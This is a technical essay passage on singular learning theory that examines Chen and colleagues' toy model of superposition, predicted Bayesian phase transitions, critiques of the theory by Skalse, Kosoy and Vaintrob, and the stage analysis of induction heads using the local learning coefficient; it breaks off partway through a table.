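Elhage and colleagues had already found the polygons, the jumps between them when the data change, and the jumps during training. They had no reason to ask how a Bayesian posterior would change with the number of data samples. Chen and colleagues asked this in October 2023 for a network with six features and two hidden dimensions. They calculated that most of the posterior should lie near a pentagon below about 600 data samples and near a hexagon above that. When they sampled the posterior, the switch came between 600 and 700. The prediction was new and it could have failed. How much it supports SLT depends on which parts of the free energy formula produced the figure of 600, and on whether the same formula explains the jumps in training.

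### The loss as an explicit formula

In this version of the model, each input contains exactly one of the six features, chosen with equal probability, and the feature's value x is a random number between 0 and 1. For each feature, the network has two weights, which form the feature's vector in the plane, and one bias, for a total of 18 parameters.

Suppose feature 1 is present with value x. Its own output is ReLU(l²x + b), where l is the length of its vector and b its bias, and should equal x. The output for any other feature is ReLU(px + b), where p is the inner product of the two features' vectors and b is the other feature's bias, and should be zero. Chen and colleagues integrated the squared errors over x to get a formula for the loss in terms of lengths, angles and biases. For example, if p is positive and b lies between −p and 0, the other feature's output is wrongly positive when x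 exceeds −b/p, and its average squared error is (p + b)³/(3p).

In the pentagon, each of the five vectors has length 1.170 and each of the five biases is −0.282. Neighbouring vectors are 72 degrees apart, so their overlap is 1.170² × cos 72° ≈ 0.423. The false output on one neighbour adds (0.423 − 0.282)³/(3 × 0.423) ≈ 0.0022 to the loss, and the two neighbours together add 0.0044. The error in the feature's own output adds another 0.0114, so the average loss is about 0.0158 when one of the five features appears. The sixth feature has no vector. When it appears, the network outputs zero and the loss averages 1/3, the mean of x². The average over all six features is (5 × 0.0158 + 0.3333)/6 ≈ 0.0687.

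In the hexagon, neighbouring vectors are only 60 degrees apart, so they overlap more than in the pentagon. The biases are therefore more negative (−0.618) and the vectors longer (1.321). The network then outputs zero for any feature whose value is below 0.35, compared with 0.21 in the pentagon. The loss on each feature is 0.0482, three times the loss on a represented feature in the pentagon. But the hexagon represents every feature, so its overall loss is also 0.0482, the lowest among the solutions that Chen and colleagues found.

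### The catalogue of polygons

Chen and colleagues used the formula for the loss to prove that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points whenever the network has at least as many features as the polygon has corners. For the pentagon and the hexagon, the proof reduces to two polynomial equations in the length and the bias, which they solved by computer. For six features, they catalogued 18 families of critical points, all based on squares, pentagons or hexagons, but they do not claim the list is complete.

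The families differ in what the network does with features outside the polygon. In the simplest option, a negative bias keeps the output at zero. Alternatively, the feature has a vector of length zero and a bias of exactly 1/12, so the network outputs 1/12 for it whatever the input is. This is the best constant answer because the feature is present one time in six and averages 1/2 when present. Outputting 1/12 instead of zero lowers the pentagon's loss from 0.0687 to 0.0618.

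Squares can also have dead corners, whose biases are so negative that their outputs never become active. A square with one dead corner represents only three features. If all four corners are dead and the other two biases are also negative, the network outputs zero for every input and its loss is 1/3. Small changes to the parameters then have no effect on the output, so λ is 0.

### Why λ is 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon

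Near both solutions, the loss is quadratic in some directions and flat in the rest, so λ is half the number of quadratic directions.

The hexagon has 18 parameters. Rotating the whole figure in the plane changes no overlap, so the loss stays the same. Any other small change raises the loss, which leaves 17 directions and gives λ = 17/2 = 8.5.

The pentagon can also be rotated without changing the loss, but its sixth feature adds three free directions. As long as that feature's bias is negative and its vector short, small changes to its two weights and bias don't change any output. That leaves 14 directions that affect the loss, so λ = 7. If the sixth bias is 1/12 instead, the sixth output is active, so any change in the bias or the vector affects the loss. The pentagon with a constant output therefore has 17 such directions and λ = 8.5, like the hexagon.

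This count doesn't require SLT. Chen and colleagues note that the free energy formula for points of this kind, which they call minimally singular, can be derived with simpler techniques than Watanabe's. SLT's distinctive mathematics deals with solutions where counting fails, such as the quartic valley with λ = 1/4, and neither the pentagon nor the hexagon is one of these.

### The predicted switch

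Chen and colleagues compared the solutions by their free energies, n·L + λ·log n + c, and assumed that the prior accounts for most of the constant c. Their prior is a standard normal distribution on every parameter, which favours small weights. They set c to half the sum of the squared parameters. The hexagon has more and longer vectors and larger biases, so its constant is larger. The table gives their values for five solutions, with LLC estimates beside the exact λ.

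| Solution | Loss | Exact λ | Estimated λ | Prior term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.1111 | unknown | 5.3 | 2.00 |
| Square with a constant output | 0.1042 | unknown | 5.8 | 2.00 |
| Pentagon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 | 3.62 |
| Pentagon with a constant output | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 3.63 |
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 | 6.38 |

The hexagon's loss is lower than the pentagon's by 0.02055, its λ is higher by 1.5, and its prior term is higher by 2.7535. The two free energies are equal when

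0.02055·n = 1.5·log n + 2.7535

The solution is n ≈ 601, where the hexagon's better fit lowers its free energy by 601 × 0.02055 ≈ 12.35. Its extra complexity raises the free energy by 1.5 × log 601 ≈ 9.60 and its larger weights raise it by 2.75, which also add up to 12.35.

The formula also implies that the pentagon with a constant output should never hold most of the posterior. It has lower loss but higher λ than the plain pentagon, so it overtakes it only from about 1,600 samples, and by then the hexagon should be far more probable than either.

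Most of the delay in the crossing comes from the difference in λ. Without the prior term, the crossing moves from 601 samples to about 445. If both solutions had the same λ, only the prior would delay the hexagon, and the crossing would come at 2.7535/0.02055 ≈ 134 samples. The Bayesian information criterion, a standard rule for comparing models, likewise gives both solutions the same complexity penalty, ½·log n for each of the 18 parameters in the network they share. Without the prior term or the difference in λ, the hexagon would be preferred at any sample size.

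The exact figure of 601 is less reliable, because the constant is incomplete. For solutions this simple, Laplace's method can approximate the free energy by treating the loss around each solution as a quadratic bowl. It gives ½·log n for each direction in which the loss rises, as before, but also subtracts ½·log 2π for each. The hexagon has three more such directions, so the log 2π terms lower its free energy by 1.5 × log 2π ≈ 2.76 relative to the pentagon. That cancels the prior term almost exactly and moves the crossing back to about 445. The steepness of the two bowls and the room that the sixth feature has in the pentagon would move it again, by about 55 samples for each unit of free energy. Even if every term that Chen and colleagues included is right, 601 is so close to the observed switch partly by luck.

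### Sampling the posterior

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction by drawing parameter settings from the posterior with a Markov chain Monte Carlo sampler, which moves randomly through parameter space and visits each region in proportion to its posterior weight. They generated ten data sets for each sample size. For each data set, they ran six chains from random starting points for 5,000 steps after a warm-up of 500 and kept every tenth step, which gave 3,000 parameter settings.

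The researchers classified each parameter setting by the number of corners in the outline of the model's six vectors and the number of positive biases. A setting can have five corners without being close to a true pentagon, so they also clustered similar settings, ignoring rotations and the order of the features, and inspected examples from each cluster. The inspections at 500, 700 and 1,000 samples confirmed that the largest group changes from pentagons to hexagons between 600 and 700 samples. Pentagons with a constant output were also present throughout but were much less common, consistent with the formula.

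The comparison works only in a limited range of sample sizes. Below about 400 samples, the posterior is so spread out that many settings lie far from any known solution, and squares with dead corners begin to appear. Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into any agreement there. With 4,000 samples, the posterior is so concentrated that chains rarely leave the region where they start, so the share of hexagons mostly depends on how many chains started near a hexagon. The free energy formula becomes exact as the sample size n grows, but the sampler works only at moderate n. In the range where both can be trusted, Chen and colleagues found only one change of the dominant solution, from pentagon to hexagon.

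They repeated the exercise with fewer features. With four, the square dominated the posterior at every sample size, but this is a weak test because the square reconstructs every input perfectly and no triangle can match its loss. With five, the posterior moved from the square to the pentagon, as predicted. The square with a constant output never dominated, even though its loss is lower than the plain square's.

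The theory's prediction is less precise for five features than for six, because the square has no single λ. The loss is not smooth there, and its curvature depends on the direction of approach. Chen and colleagues obtained values of λ from 4 to 5.5. Combined with the losses and prior terms, these put the switch to the pentagon anywhere between about 186 and 383 samples. The sampling agreed with the predicted order of the solutions, but the theory gave no single critical sample size to check the sampling against.

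### A missing factor of one half

An inconsistency in the paper affects its main result. Chen and colleagues define the model's probability for an input as proportional to exp(−½ × squared error) and say the sampler used this definition, but the loss in their free energy formula leaves out the ½. With the ½ included consistently, the hexagon gains only about 0.0103 per sample, and the predicted crossing occurs at more than twice the sample size.

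| Terms included | Crossing with the paper's loss | Crossing with the ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, λ and prior | 601 | 1,317 |
| Loss and λ | 445 | 1,010 |
| Loss and prior, equal λ | 134 | 268 |

Two explanations could reconcile the table with a switch at 600 to 700. The sampler's code may also have left out the ½, in which case the original calculation stands. Or the sampler may have used the ½, and the constants missing from the formula made up for the error. For a switch at 650, those constants would have to lower the hexagon's free energy by about 5.8 relative to the pentagon's. The 2π terms alone account for 2.8 of this, so the second explanation is plausible.

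How sharply the posterior switches from pentagons to hexagons is evidence about whether the formula should include the ½. Without the ½, the hexagon's weight at 1,000 samples should be about 1,700 times the pentagon's, which would leave about two pentagons among 3,000 settings. With the ½ and a crossing at 650, the ratio would be only about 19, which would leave around 150 pentagons. Chen and colleagues describe a separate minor cluster of pentagons in one run at 1,000 samples. This points towards the ½, but random differences between data sets could also produce such a cluster. The code released with the preprint would settle the question.

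The comparison with ordinary model selection holds in either case. If the pentagon and hexagon had equal λ, the predicted crossing would be at 134 or 268 samples, depending on the factor of ½, both far below the observed switch. The later switch requires a penalty on the hexagon's three extra constrained directions, which Watanabe's formula supplies through the λ·log n term. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the pentagon has a smaller effective number of parameters than the hexagon and that this delays the switch by hundreds of samples, but it does not establish the critical sample size to within a hundred.

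### The training runs

Chen and colleagues also trained the network by gradient descent in two sets of runs, both on a fixed training set of 1,000 samples. In the first set, they started 30 runs near a square, with a little random noise, and trained for 4,500 passes through the data. They chose this start so that the runs would pass through high-loss solutions, where jumps are easier to see. Even so, only seven or eight of the 30 runs moved from one plateau to another.

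One of these runs first settled at a square with one dead corner and two constant outputs, a solution that represents three features. The dead corner then became active, giving four features. Finally, one of the remaining two features acquired a vector and the square became a pentagon. The formula gives losses of 0.153, 0.104 and 0.069 for the three plateaus. Separate, more careful runs of the sampler gave λ estimates of 4.1, 5.8 and 7.7 for the same solutions. In every run with a jump, the loss stepped down as the estimate of λ stepped up, a pattern that Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases".

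The second set had 400 runs of 5,000 passes each, which started from settings sampled from the posterior at n = 100. At this small sample size, the posterior includes many poor solutions, so the runs began in widely varied places. They too spent most of their time on plateaus, at losses that match the catalogue, and the plateaus with lower loss had higher estimates of λ.

The plateaus match the catalogue of critical points, which is good evidence that the same critical points shape both Bayesian learning and gradient-based training. But the plateaus can be explained without Bayesian theory, because any method that follows the gradient slows down where the gradient is small. Chen and colleagues make this point, citing a general principle of nonlinear dynamics. They present the link between jumps in training and Bayesian transitions as a conjecture, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which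 holds that every jump in training has an underlying Bayesian transition between the same two solutions.

The transition from pentagon to hexagon, the only Bayesian transition that their sampling confirmed with exact values of λ, never occurred in training. They suggest that it may happen with a low probability per step. Its absence is consistent with SLT, since gradient descent can get stuck where a posterior would not. But the strongest evidence for the formula and the evidence from training therefore concern different pairs of solutions.

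### How the formula fits the jumps in training

For jumps that did occur, Chen and colleagues asked whether the formula implies a Bayesian transition between the same two solutions. If one ignores the constants, the critical sample size solves

n/log n = −Δλ/ΔL

where Δλ and ΔL are the changes in λ and in the loss. The loss falls in every jump, so the equation has a solution of the relevant kind only if λ rises, a condition that Murfet, a co-author, proposes to check in larger networks by comparing estimates. In the toy model, the estimated λ rose in every jump.

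The equation also implies that, in a sequence of Bayesian transitions, each step must reduce the loss by less per unit increase in λ than the step before. The run described above fits this. The loss fell by 0.049 as λ rose by 1.7 in the first step, and by 0.035 as λ rose by 1.9 in the second. This is a slightly stronger test than the sign of Δλ, although most accounts of learning with diminishing returns would predict the same.

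Most of these checks involve squares, where the loss lacks the smoothness that Watanabe's proof requires. With six features, nobody has an exact λ for the standard square or its versions with constant outputs, so Chen and colleagues relied on noisy estimates.

For the jump from the square with a constant output to the pentagon, Chen and colleagues use Δλ = 2, which is close to the difference between the two estimates, and obtain a critical sample size of about 380. Using the exact value of 7 for the pentagon and keeping the estimate of 5.8 for the square reduces Δλ to 1.2 and the critical size to about 237. The square's estimate has a standard deviation of 1.5 across independent chains, so Δλ could be anywhere from 2.8 to slightly negative within one standard deviation. The sampling experiments cannot check either critical size because both are below 400 samples.

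For jumps between squares with several dead corners, the critical sample sizes are even smaller, and small changes in λ or in the constants determine whether the curves cross. Chen and colleagues include the prior terms in a second analysis and find evidence for Bayesian transitions behind most of the jumps, but they call the result inconclusive for two of them.

Exact values are known on both sides of one observed jump, in which some runs moved from the pentagon to the pentagon with a constant output and λ rose from 7 to 8.5. The formula puts the crossing between these two at about 1,600 samples, but the runs jumped with 1,000. At 1,000 samples, the formula gives the plain pentagon about 30 times the weight of the version with a constant output. This doesn't contradict the hypothesis, which requires only that a crossing exist at some sample size, but it shows that the hypothesis ties training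 only loosely to the posterior for the data actually used.

### Negative estimates

Another problem is that the LLC estimates in the training runs were negative at some of the most degenerate squares. These squares have a high loss, and the sampler can move from them into the region of a better solution, where the loss is lower than at the starting point.

Chen and colleagues avoided this by taking smaller steps. For their careful estimates, they grouped the 18 solutions by loss and chose a step size by hand for each group, from 0.0000005 for the most degenerate squares to 0.00005 for the pentagons and the hexagon. They ran ten chains of 10,000 steps for each solution and discarded any chain that spent more than 5 percent of its time below the starting loss. The resulting estimates are all zero or positive, but they are too high at the three solutions where the exact value is available, by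 6 percent for the hexagon, 10 percent for the pentagon, and 17 percent for the pentagon with a constant output. The estimate for the pentagon with a constant output is well above the estimate for the hexagon, although both solutions have λ = 8.5.

During a training run, one can't choose the step size this way, because nobody knows in advance which solutions the network will reach. The training curves therefore use one setting throughout, with chains of 500 steps. Chen and colleagues argue that the estimates are still in the correct order even when their values are wrong, and the opposing staircases depend only on the order. The critical sample sizes, however, depend on the values, because Δλ appears directly in the equation. The toy model is the easiest case for the estimator outside linear networks, since it has 18 parameters and a known formula for the loss. Murfet's proposal to compare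 estimates in larger networks relies on the same procedure, but those networks have no catalogue of solutions for tuning it.

### Later work on the model

The model has since become a common exercise for newcomers to developmental interpretability. Nunez, for example, used it in a project for a 2024 AI alignment course to look for critical periods in training like those in animal development. Others have reproduced the results of Chen and colleagues and tracked the loss and LLC estimates on less sparse data, where several features can be present at once. The polygons' exact losses and λ values hold only for inputs with a single feature, so they don't cover this case, and the experiments ended without firm conclusions.

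Statisticians have also studied the training paths. *Phase transitions in Stochastic Gradient Descent, from a High-dimensional Data Visualisation Perspective* (2025) treats the two hidden dimensions as a projection of six-dimensional data and animates how the projection changes as the network learns. The writer admits having no idea why the problem is interesting, except perhaps as a way to find a two-dimensional view that reveals the data's structure.

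Research papers, including Lakkapragada's and *Emergent phases of superposition*, have also returned to the model. A harder test of SLT would use two solutions for which counting directions gives the wrong λ, at sample sizes where the sampler still works. In this model, the squares come closest to meeting these conditions, but the test would first require an exact value for their λ.

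## Whether a Bayesian theory describes networks trained by gradient descent

Watanabe's free energy formula describes how a posterior changes as the number of samples n grows. Elhage et al. and Olsson et al. recorded jumps in single networks as an optimizer adjusted the weights. The developmental interpretability program began with the conjecture that most such jumps are transitions in SLT's sense, but in May 2024 Murfet told Filan that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent still had no rigorous justification.

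### Two kinds of learning

In Bayesian learning, each new sample multiplies the weight of every parameter setting by the probability that the setting gave to that sample, so weight can shift between regions of parameter space however far apart they are. A network trained by gradient descent has to move through the settings in between. Its data may also stay fixed, as in the toy-model runs of Chen and colleagues, which used the same 1,000 samples throughout, so the sample size n stayed constant while the loss fell. A language model does see new text at each step, which makes steps resemble samples, but training never reweights all possible settings based on that text.

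Gradient descent also produces a single network, whereas a Bayesian learner averages the predictions of all parameter settings, weighted by the posterior. Watanabe's result that the excess error is about λ/n applies to this average. In a regular model with enough training data, the Bayesian average, the setting with the highest posterior density and the setting with the highest likelihood all have the same error on new data. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That’s Good* (2020) points out that in singular models these errors remain different, and that the Bayesian average does better.

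Watanabe's theory includes a quantity closer to an engineer's test error, the Gibbs generalization error. This is the expected error of one parameter setting drawn at random from the posterior, and it depends on λ and a second number, the singular fluctuation. Applying it to ordinary training would require showing that the end points of many training runs are distributed roughly like draws from the posterior. Murfet told Filan that he did not know whether this was true.

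### Where the two kinds of learning agree

The best evidence for a connection between the Bayesian theory and gradient descent comes from deep linear networks. When their initial weights are small, these networks first learn a crude approximation of the target matrix, then refine it one component at a time, starting with the strongest.

The two-weight network from the discussion of rival explanations shows why. If the correct output is s·x rather than x, both weights grow at a rate proportional to s while they are small. A component with s = 0.5 therefore emerges about five times sooner than one with s = 0.1. Each new component lowers the loss and raises λ.

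A posterior includes the components in the same order as training, but for a different reason. A component of strength s lowers the loss by about s², and the posterior includes it once n·s² exceeds the penalty it adds. If each component raises λ by 2, then ignoring constants, the stronger component enters at about 26 samples and the weaker one at about 1,460. These intervals don't match those in training, and the order can match without either process approximating the other.

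Murfet thinks the SLT account of learning is exactly right for deep linear networks. He also told Filan that even there, the behaviour of gradient descent had been only partly proved, and that going from there to networks in general is a big leap. Chen and colleagues cite one extension, in which researchers have shown that gradient descent learns target functions of increasing complexity in a family of simple non-linear models.

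### The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis

Chen and colleagues' Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that every jump in training has a Bayesian transition behind it. Not every Bayesian transition need produce a jump in training, because a posterior can move between regions that are far apart or separated by a high ridge in the loss, and gradient descent may never make that move.

With Δc for the change in the constant part of the free energy, the equation for the critical sample size becomes

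n·ΔL + Δλ·log n + Δc = 0

Because the loss falls in a jump, the equation can very probably be solved if λ and the constant both rise. If both fall, the later solution has the lower free energy at every sample size and there is no Bayesian transition. If one rises and the other falls, the answer has to be calculated. For example, if the loss falls by 0.02, λ falls by 1 and the constant rises by 5, the two free energies cross at about 52 samples.

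So a fall in λ during a jump does not refute the hypothesis by itself. Refuting it requires a jump in which the constant also falls or rises too little to produce a crossing. Two of the observed jumps remained inconclusive even in the toy model, where Chen and colleagues could approximate the constant from the prior. The hypothesis matters most for large networks, but it is also hardest to refute there because nobody knows the constant. This is partly because ordinary training rarely comes with an explicit prior.

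The program later reported that λ fell in small transformers while the loss stayed level. The free energy formula favours a change in this direction, but the finding counts against the antecedent hypothesis. Unless the constants outweigh the difference in λ, the posterior would favour the later, simpler solution at every sample size, so no Bayesian transition would correspond to the change seen in training.

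The hypothesis is also harder to apply to large networks, because it assumes that training lingers near one solution and then another. Murfet told Filan that a language model may reach a critical point for one structure while it steadily memorizes the names of US presidents elsewhere, so the total loss never levels off. He expects most transitions to involve only some of the weights and some of the data. To look for them, the group freezes all the weights except those of one part, such as an attention head, and estimates the LLC of that part as if it were a separate model. For language models, the hypothesis would have to be about such parts.

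### Skalse's criticism

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts the step from gradient descent to Bayesian learning and attacks what comes after it. He had attended the Berkeley conference that year and had earlier worked on why neural networks generalize. His starting point is a network with 500,000 parameters that learns to recognize handwritten digits from 50,000 images. The same network can usually fit correct labels on the training images together with random labels on the test images. It can therefore represent many functions that match the training data and fail on everything else, yet training finds one that works. His argument that SLT does not explain this has four premises:

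- What a Bayesian learner prefers depends on its prior over parameters and on the parameter-function map, which assigns to each parameter setting the function it computes.
- SLT's theorems hold for nearly any prior and for any sufficiently smooth map, so they do not tell us which functions a neural network prefers.
- A low λ need not mean a simple function.
- The theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization.

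Skalse illustrated the third premise with a 15-parameter model that computes polynomials:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

Suppose the only data point is f(1) = 1. The simplest fit is the constant function 1, but Skalse argued that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because its five parameters can change in many ways without changing their product. A commenter objected that the constant has by far the lowest λ, since any one of the other 14 parameters can vary freely while the rest stay at zero.

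The definition of λ supports neither of them. When the data cover many values of x, the loss near either solution is quadratic in the errors of the five coefficients, and each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ. Writing a coefficient as a product of several parameters doesn't change that 1/2, but it can raise the multiplicity m, which appears only in the smaller log log n term. So λ is 5/2 for both functions, while m is 11 for the constant and 7 for x⁴, and the higher m slightly favours the constant. With only the single data point, λ is 1/2 for both.

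The premise does not depend on the example. In the discussion under *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet agreed that one can build a model in which the intuitively simpler function has the higher λ. The identity function and lookup table of Lau and colleagues are such a case. He replied that λ is meant to measure how much more information it takes, within a given model, to refine a nearly correct parameter setting into a more accurate one, not the simplicity of the function itself.

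Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the second premise. He argued that SLT does take the parameter-function map into account, because λ depends on the map as well as on the data distribution and the prior. He is right about the definition of λ, but the general theorems do not give its value for a particular network, so someone still has to calculate it.

Murfet's main reply separated two questions. He thought SLT came close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data points can generalize at all, apart from the infinite-data limit, the difference between the posterior and gradient descent, and some technical conditions. He said SLT had no deep answer to why neural networks in particular generalize well on natural data, though it reduces this question to why λ and the singular fluctuation are low for such networks on such data. Skalse answered that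 this was exactly his criticism. He granted that the reduction was relevant and non-trivial, but expected to learn more by studying the parameter-function map directly. Murfet also conceded that some introductory posts had led readers to believe SLT had settled the second question.

Another commenter sketched how SLT might begin to answer it. Suppose a network with three hidden neurons generated the data and the learner has four. The learner can switch off its spare neuron in several ways, for instance by setting its outgoing weights to zero and leaving the incoming ones free. This freedom lowers λ, so learning should be easier when the data come from a smaller network. Skalse asked whether this assumes that the network's inductive bias matches ours. The commenter answered that it assumes only that small networks resemble the processes that generate real data, which is still an assumption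 about the world.

Skalse is right that a posterior can need a great deal of data to approach its infinite-data limit. Take two parameters between −1 and 1, with a uniform prior and the loss x²y². The loss is zero along both axes, and in the limit the posterior concentrates at the origin, where they cross. With a million samples, only about 42 percent of the posterior lies within 0.1 of the origin in both parameters, and with a trillion samples about 69 percent. Convergence is slow because the origin has the same λ as the rest of the axes, 1/2, and differs only in its higher multiplicity. When two regions differ in λ, the posterior comes to favor one over the other much faster.

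Murfet answered that whether a formula for large n works at moderate n has to be tested by experiment. He cited the toy model, where the formula had worked better than the group expected.

Skalse rejected the objection that SLT is Bayesian and training is not. He considers gradient descent empirically similar to Bayesian sampling and, to a first approximation, equivalent to picking at random among the parameter settings that fit the training data. Murfet thought the two probably differ more than that. A commenter who had studied networks that learn modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock) thought they differ much more, because some of these networks memorize their examples even though a general solution exists. Skalse replied that the memorizing solution also has some posterior weight, so a random draw should sometimes find it, and asked whether it turns up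 more often than the theory predicts.

Counting these cases would be a good test, but only of where training ends. The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is about the solutions that training passes through on the way, and two processes can reach the same final solutions through different intermediate ones.

### Kosoy's missing pieces

Kosoy reached a similar verdict in her review of Hoogland and colleagues, about a year after Skalse's post, though she was more hopeful. To link the theory to practical training, she suggested extending it from ideal Bayesian inference to gradient descent or another feasible procedure, such as a Markov chain Monte Carlo method that reaches the posterior if run long enough. λ determines how many samples a Bayesian learner needs, and Kosoy wondered whether some other geometric quantity determines such a procedure's relaxation time, which is how long it takes to settle.

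In the toy model, such a quantity might explain why the sampling chains got stuck at 4,000 samples and why gradient descent never turned a pentagon into a hexagon. The free energies determine which polygon has the most posterior probability, but not whether a process that moves in small steps will reach it in a reasonable time. The antecedent hypothesis doesn't settle this either, because it starts from the jumps that did occur.

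Kosoy's other missing piece is an account of what distinguishes neural networks from singular models in general, a question Murfet had left open in his exchange with Skalse. She suggested that it could be a universality property that explains why transformers, or something like them, work about as well as any architecture can. It could also be a proven relation between λ for particular architectures and another, independently justified measure of simplicity. With both pieces in place, she wrote, SLT would straightforwardly be the theory for understanding deep learning.

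The program's researchers don't dispute either point. In the discussion with Skalse, Murfet wrote that he had often said SLT was "not yet a theory of deep learning". He told Filan that the relation between the posterior and gradient descent was very tricky and seemed unlikely to be resolved soon.

### Vaintrob's criticism

In a later critique, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* (written by October 2025), Dmitry Vaintrob sets gradient descent aside and questions whether SLT's formula describes even the posterior of a realistic network. Vaintrob, who has used the LLC estimator on modular addition, grants that networks learn in a roughly Bayesian way and that SLT is exactly right for any fixed network once n is large enough. He doubts that n is ever large enough for real networks.

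Vaintrob argues that the theorems fix the number of parameters and let the number of samples n go to infinity, whereas real networks have finite data and enormous numbers of parameters. In the worst case, the number of samples needed to guarantee SLT's prediction grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. He concedes that this isn't decisive, since approximations with terrible worst-case bounds often work well in practice.

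He also argues that exact singularities are an idealization. Almost any small change to a loss function destroys its singularities, except those that come from built-in freedoms such as rescaling a neuron. For example, the loss w⁴ from earlier has λ = 1/4. If some imperfection adds 0.0001·w², the valley becomes quadratic at the very bottom, and λ is 1/2 in the limit of infinite samples, as in a regular model. But the quadratic term is larger than the quartic one only where w is below 0.01, and a posterior needs roughly a hundred million samples to become that narrow. The LLC estimator would return about 0.27 at an effective sample size of one million, and about 0.50 at one trillion. The low estimate correctly describes the valley at the scale where the sampler moves, but it is not the λ of Watanabe's theorem.

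Vaintrob gives two cases in which he thinks SLT fails as a theory of Bayesian learning. One is the grokking of modular addition. He cites a study that predicted the free energy using mean field theory, a physics method for systems with very many interacting parts, and confirmed the prediction by experiment. To a first approximation, each neuron's incoming weights are a random draw from one distribution, and each neuron contributes a fixed amount to the free energy. No single singular point dominates. The resulting coefficient is not a rational number, whereas SLT's λ always is.

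His other case is the factorization of a large weight matrix into two smaller ones, as in LoRA, a common method for adapting language models. SLT makes an interesting prediction if some of the matrix's singular values, the strengths of its components, are exactly zero and the rest are clearly larger. Vaintrob says that in trained networks most of them decline gradually, with the i-th proportional to i raised to a power between about −0.3 and −0.5. With an exponent of −0.4, the 100th value is 16 percent of the first and the 1,000th is still 6 percent, so there is no clear cutoff. He reports that SLT's prediction then has the wrong dependence on n, but he leaves out most of the mathematics and promises a fuller version. He also mentions possible ways around this problem, including that this kind of factorization may be a poor model of Bayesian learning in general.

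The closest thing to a reply is Murfet's earlier remark to Skalse that experiments are needed to determine whether the formula works at realistic sample sizes. Vaintrob asks for much the same investigation. One could run the estimator at a range of effective sample sizes, and the estimate should level off at a constant if a singularity governs the landscape. Vaintrob believes the estimate does not level off in the cases of interest.

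Vaintrob's last complaint is that singular learning theory gets credit for results that don't depend on it. In physics, each direction in which a system's energy is quadratic adds half a unit to its average energy, measured in units of its temperature. The LLC estimator counts directions in the same way, so Vaintrob calls the estimate a heat capacity. He admires several results from Timaeus, including one on how a network responds when the training distribution shifts. But he argues that these results need only the standard links between thermodynamics, information theory and Bayesian learning, some of which Watanabe developed for machine learning, and would hold without any singularities. If he is right, the success of such measurements is not evidence that the free energy formula applies.

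None of this is evidence that gradient descent approximates the posterior. According to Vaintrob, the experiments behind the mean field result used Langevin training, which adds noise so that the weights approximately sample a posterior. The experiments therefore test one Bayesian theory against another, and ordinary training could match neither.

### The LLC without the Bayesian story

Even if the link between training and the posterior fails, λ is still defined geometrically, and the estimator can still probe the loss landscape around a network's weights, however training reached them. Vaintrob's objection that the estimate depends on the scale at which the sampler moves would still apply, so estimates for two networks, or for two points in one training run, are comparable only at the same sampler settings.

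If the Bayesian theory did not describe networks trained by gradient descent, the λ·log n penalty would not explain why a network moves from one solution to another, critical sample sizes would have no counterpart in training, and λ/n would not predict the test error of a single network. A rise in the LLC would still show that the weights had become harder to change without raising the loss, but not that anything resembling a Bayesian transition had taken place.

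Even without the Bayesian theory, researchers can use the LLC as a measurement and check it against facts established in other ways. Vaintrob and Nina Panickssery did this for modular addition by comparing networks that had memorized their examples with networks that had learned the general rule. The LLC estimate tracked how long a description each learned algorithm requires. Murfet trusts changes in the LLC more than its absolute values, which suits this use. But without that theory there is no special reason to prefer the LLC to sensitivity measures that take less computation, such as those based on the Hessian, so it would have to outperform them in direct comparisons.

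## What the local learning coefficient added to the account of induction heads

Induction heads are a good place to compare the LLC with other measures because Olsson and colleagues had already worked out how to recognize these heads and roughly when they form. In February 2024, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC throughout the training of a small two-layer, attention-only language model. They chose this architecture so that they could compare their results with Anthropic's earlier work on it, and they also tested the method outside language on a transformer trained on a regression problem. The LLC curve divided the language model's training into five stages. The first two cover simpler ways of predicting text, and the next two cover the assembly of the induction circuit. The researchers found no significant change in the last stage, which takes up two thirds of training.

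### From a curve to stages

The network has 3,355,016 parameters, eight heads in each layer and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens, about a tenth of GPT-2's. A one-layer version has 263,680 fewer parameters, so the two attention layers contain about 16 percent of the total. Most of the rest are in the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back. Training lasted 50,000 steps of 100 texts each, with 1,024 tokens per text, or about five billion tokens in total.

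Hoogland and colleagues measured the LLC with 20 sampling chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint they analysed, which took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for the training run itself. For repeat runs with other random seeds, they used fewer chains and cut the compute to about 2 TPU-hours, close to that of training. They also gave the sampler the same random noise and the same batches at every checkpoint, which makes the LLC curve smoother but hides some of the sampling error.

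In the toy model of superposition, the loss and the LLC levelled off together whenever training lingered near a polygon. A language model's loss has no such plateaus. Hoogland and colleagues expected a larger network to change more gradually but still pause between changes, so they looked for pauses in the LLC curve. They fitted a smooth curve to the estimates, calculated its slope against the logarithm of the training step, and placed a stage boundary wherever the slope was zero. When a curve pauses in the middle of a rise, its slope may only come close to zero, so they also accepted points where the slope reached a minimum below a set tolerance.

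Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries depend on the checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance, and whether time is measured in steps or log steps. Once these are chosen, the procedure needs no further human judgment. The choices affect some boundaries more than others. The slope against log t is the slope against t multiplied by t, so both are zero at the same places. The peak of the LLC curve at 6,500 steps and the trough at 8,500 therefore depend on the smoothing but hardly on the time scale or the tolerance. The boundary at 900 steps is a pause in the LLC's rise, so the time scale and tolerance can affect it too. They suspect that their small vocabulary made this pause more prominent, because each common pair of tokens appears more often.

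### The five stages

| Steps | LLC estimate | What changed in the network | Source of the main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | rises | predicts from the current token alone | Hoogland and colleagues |
| 900–6,500 | rises | uses position and learns common short sequences | Hoogland and colleagues |
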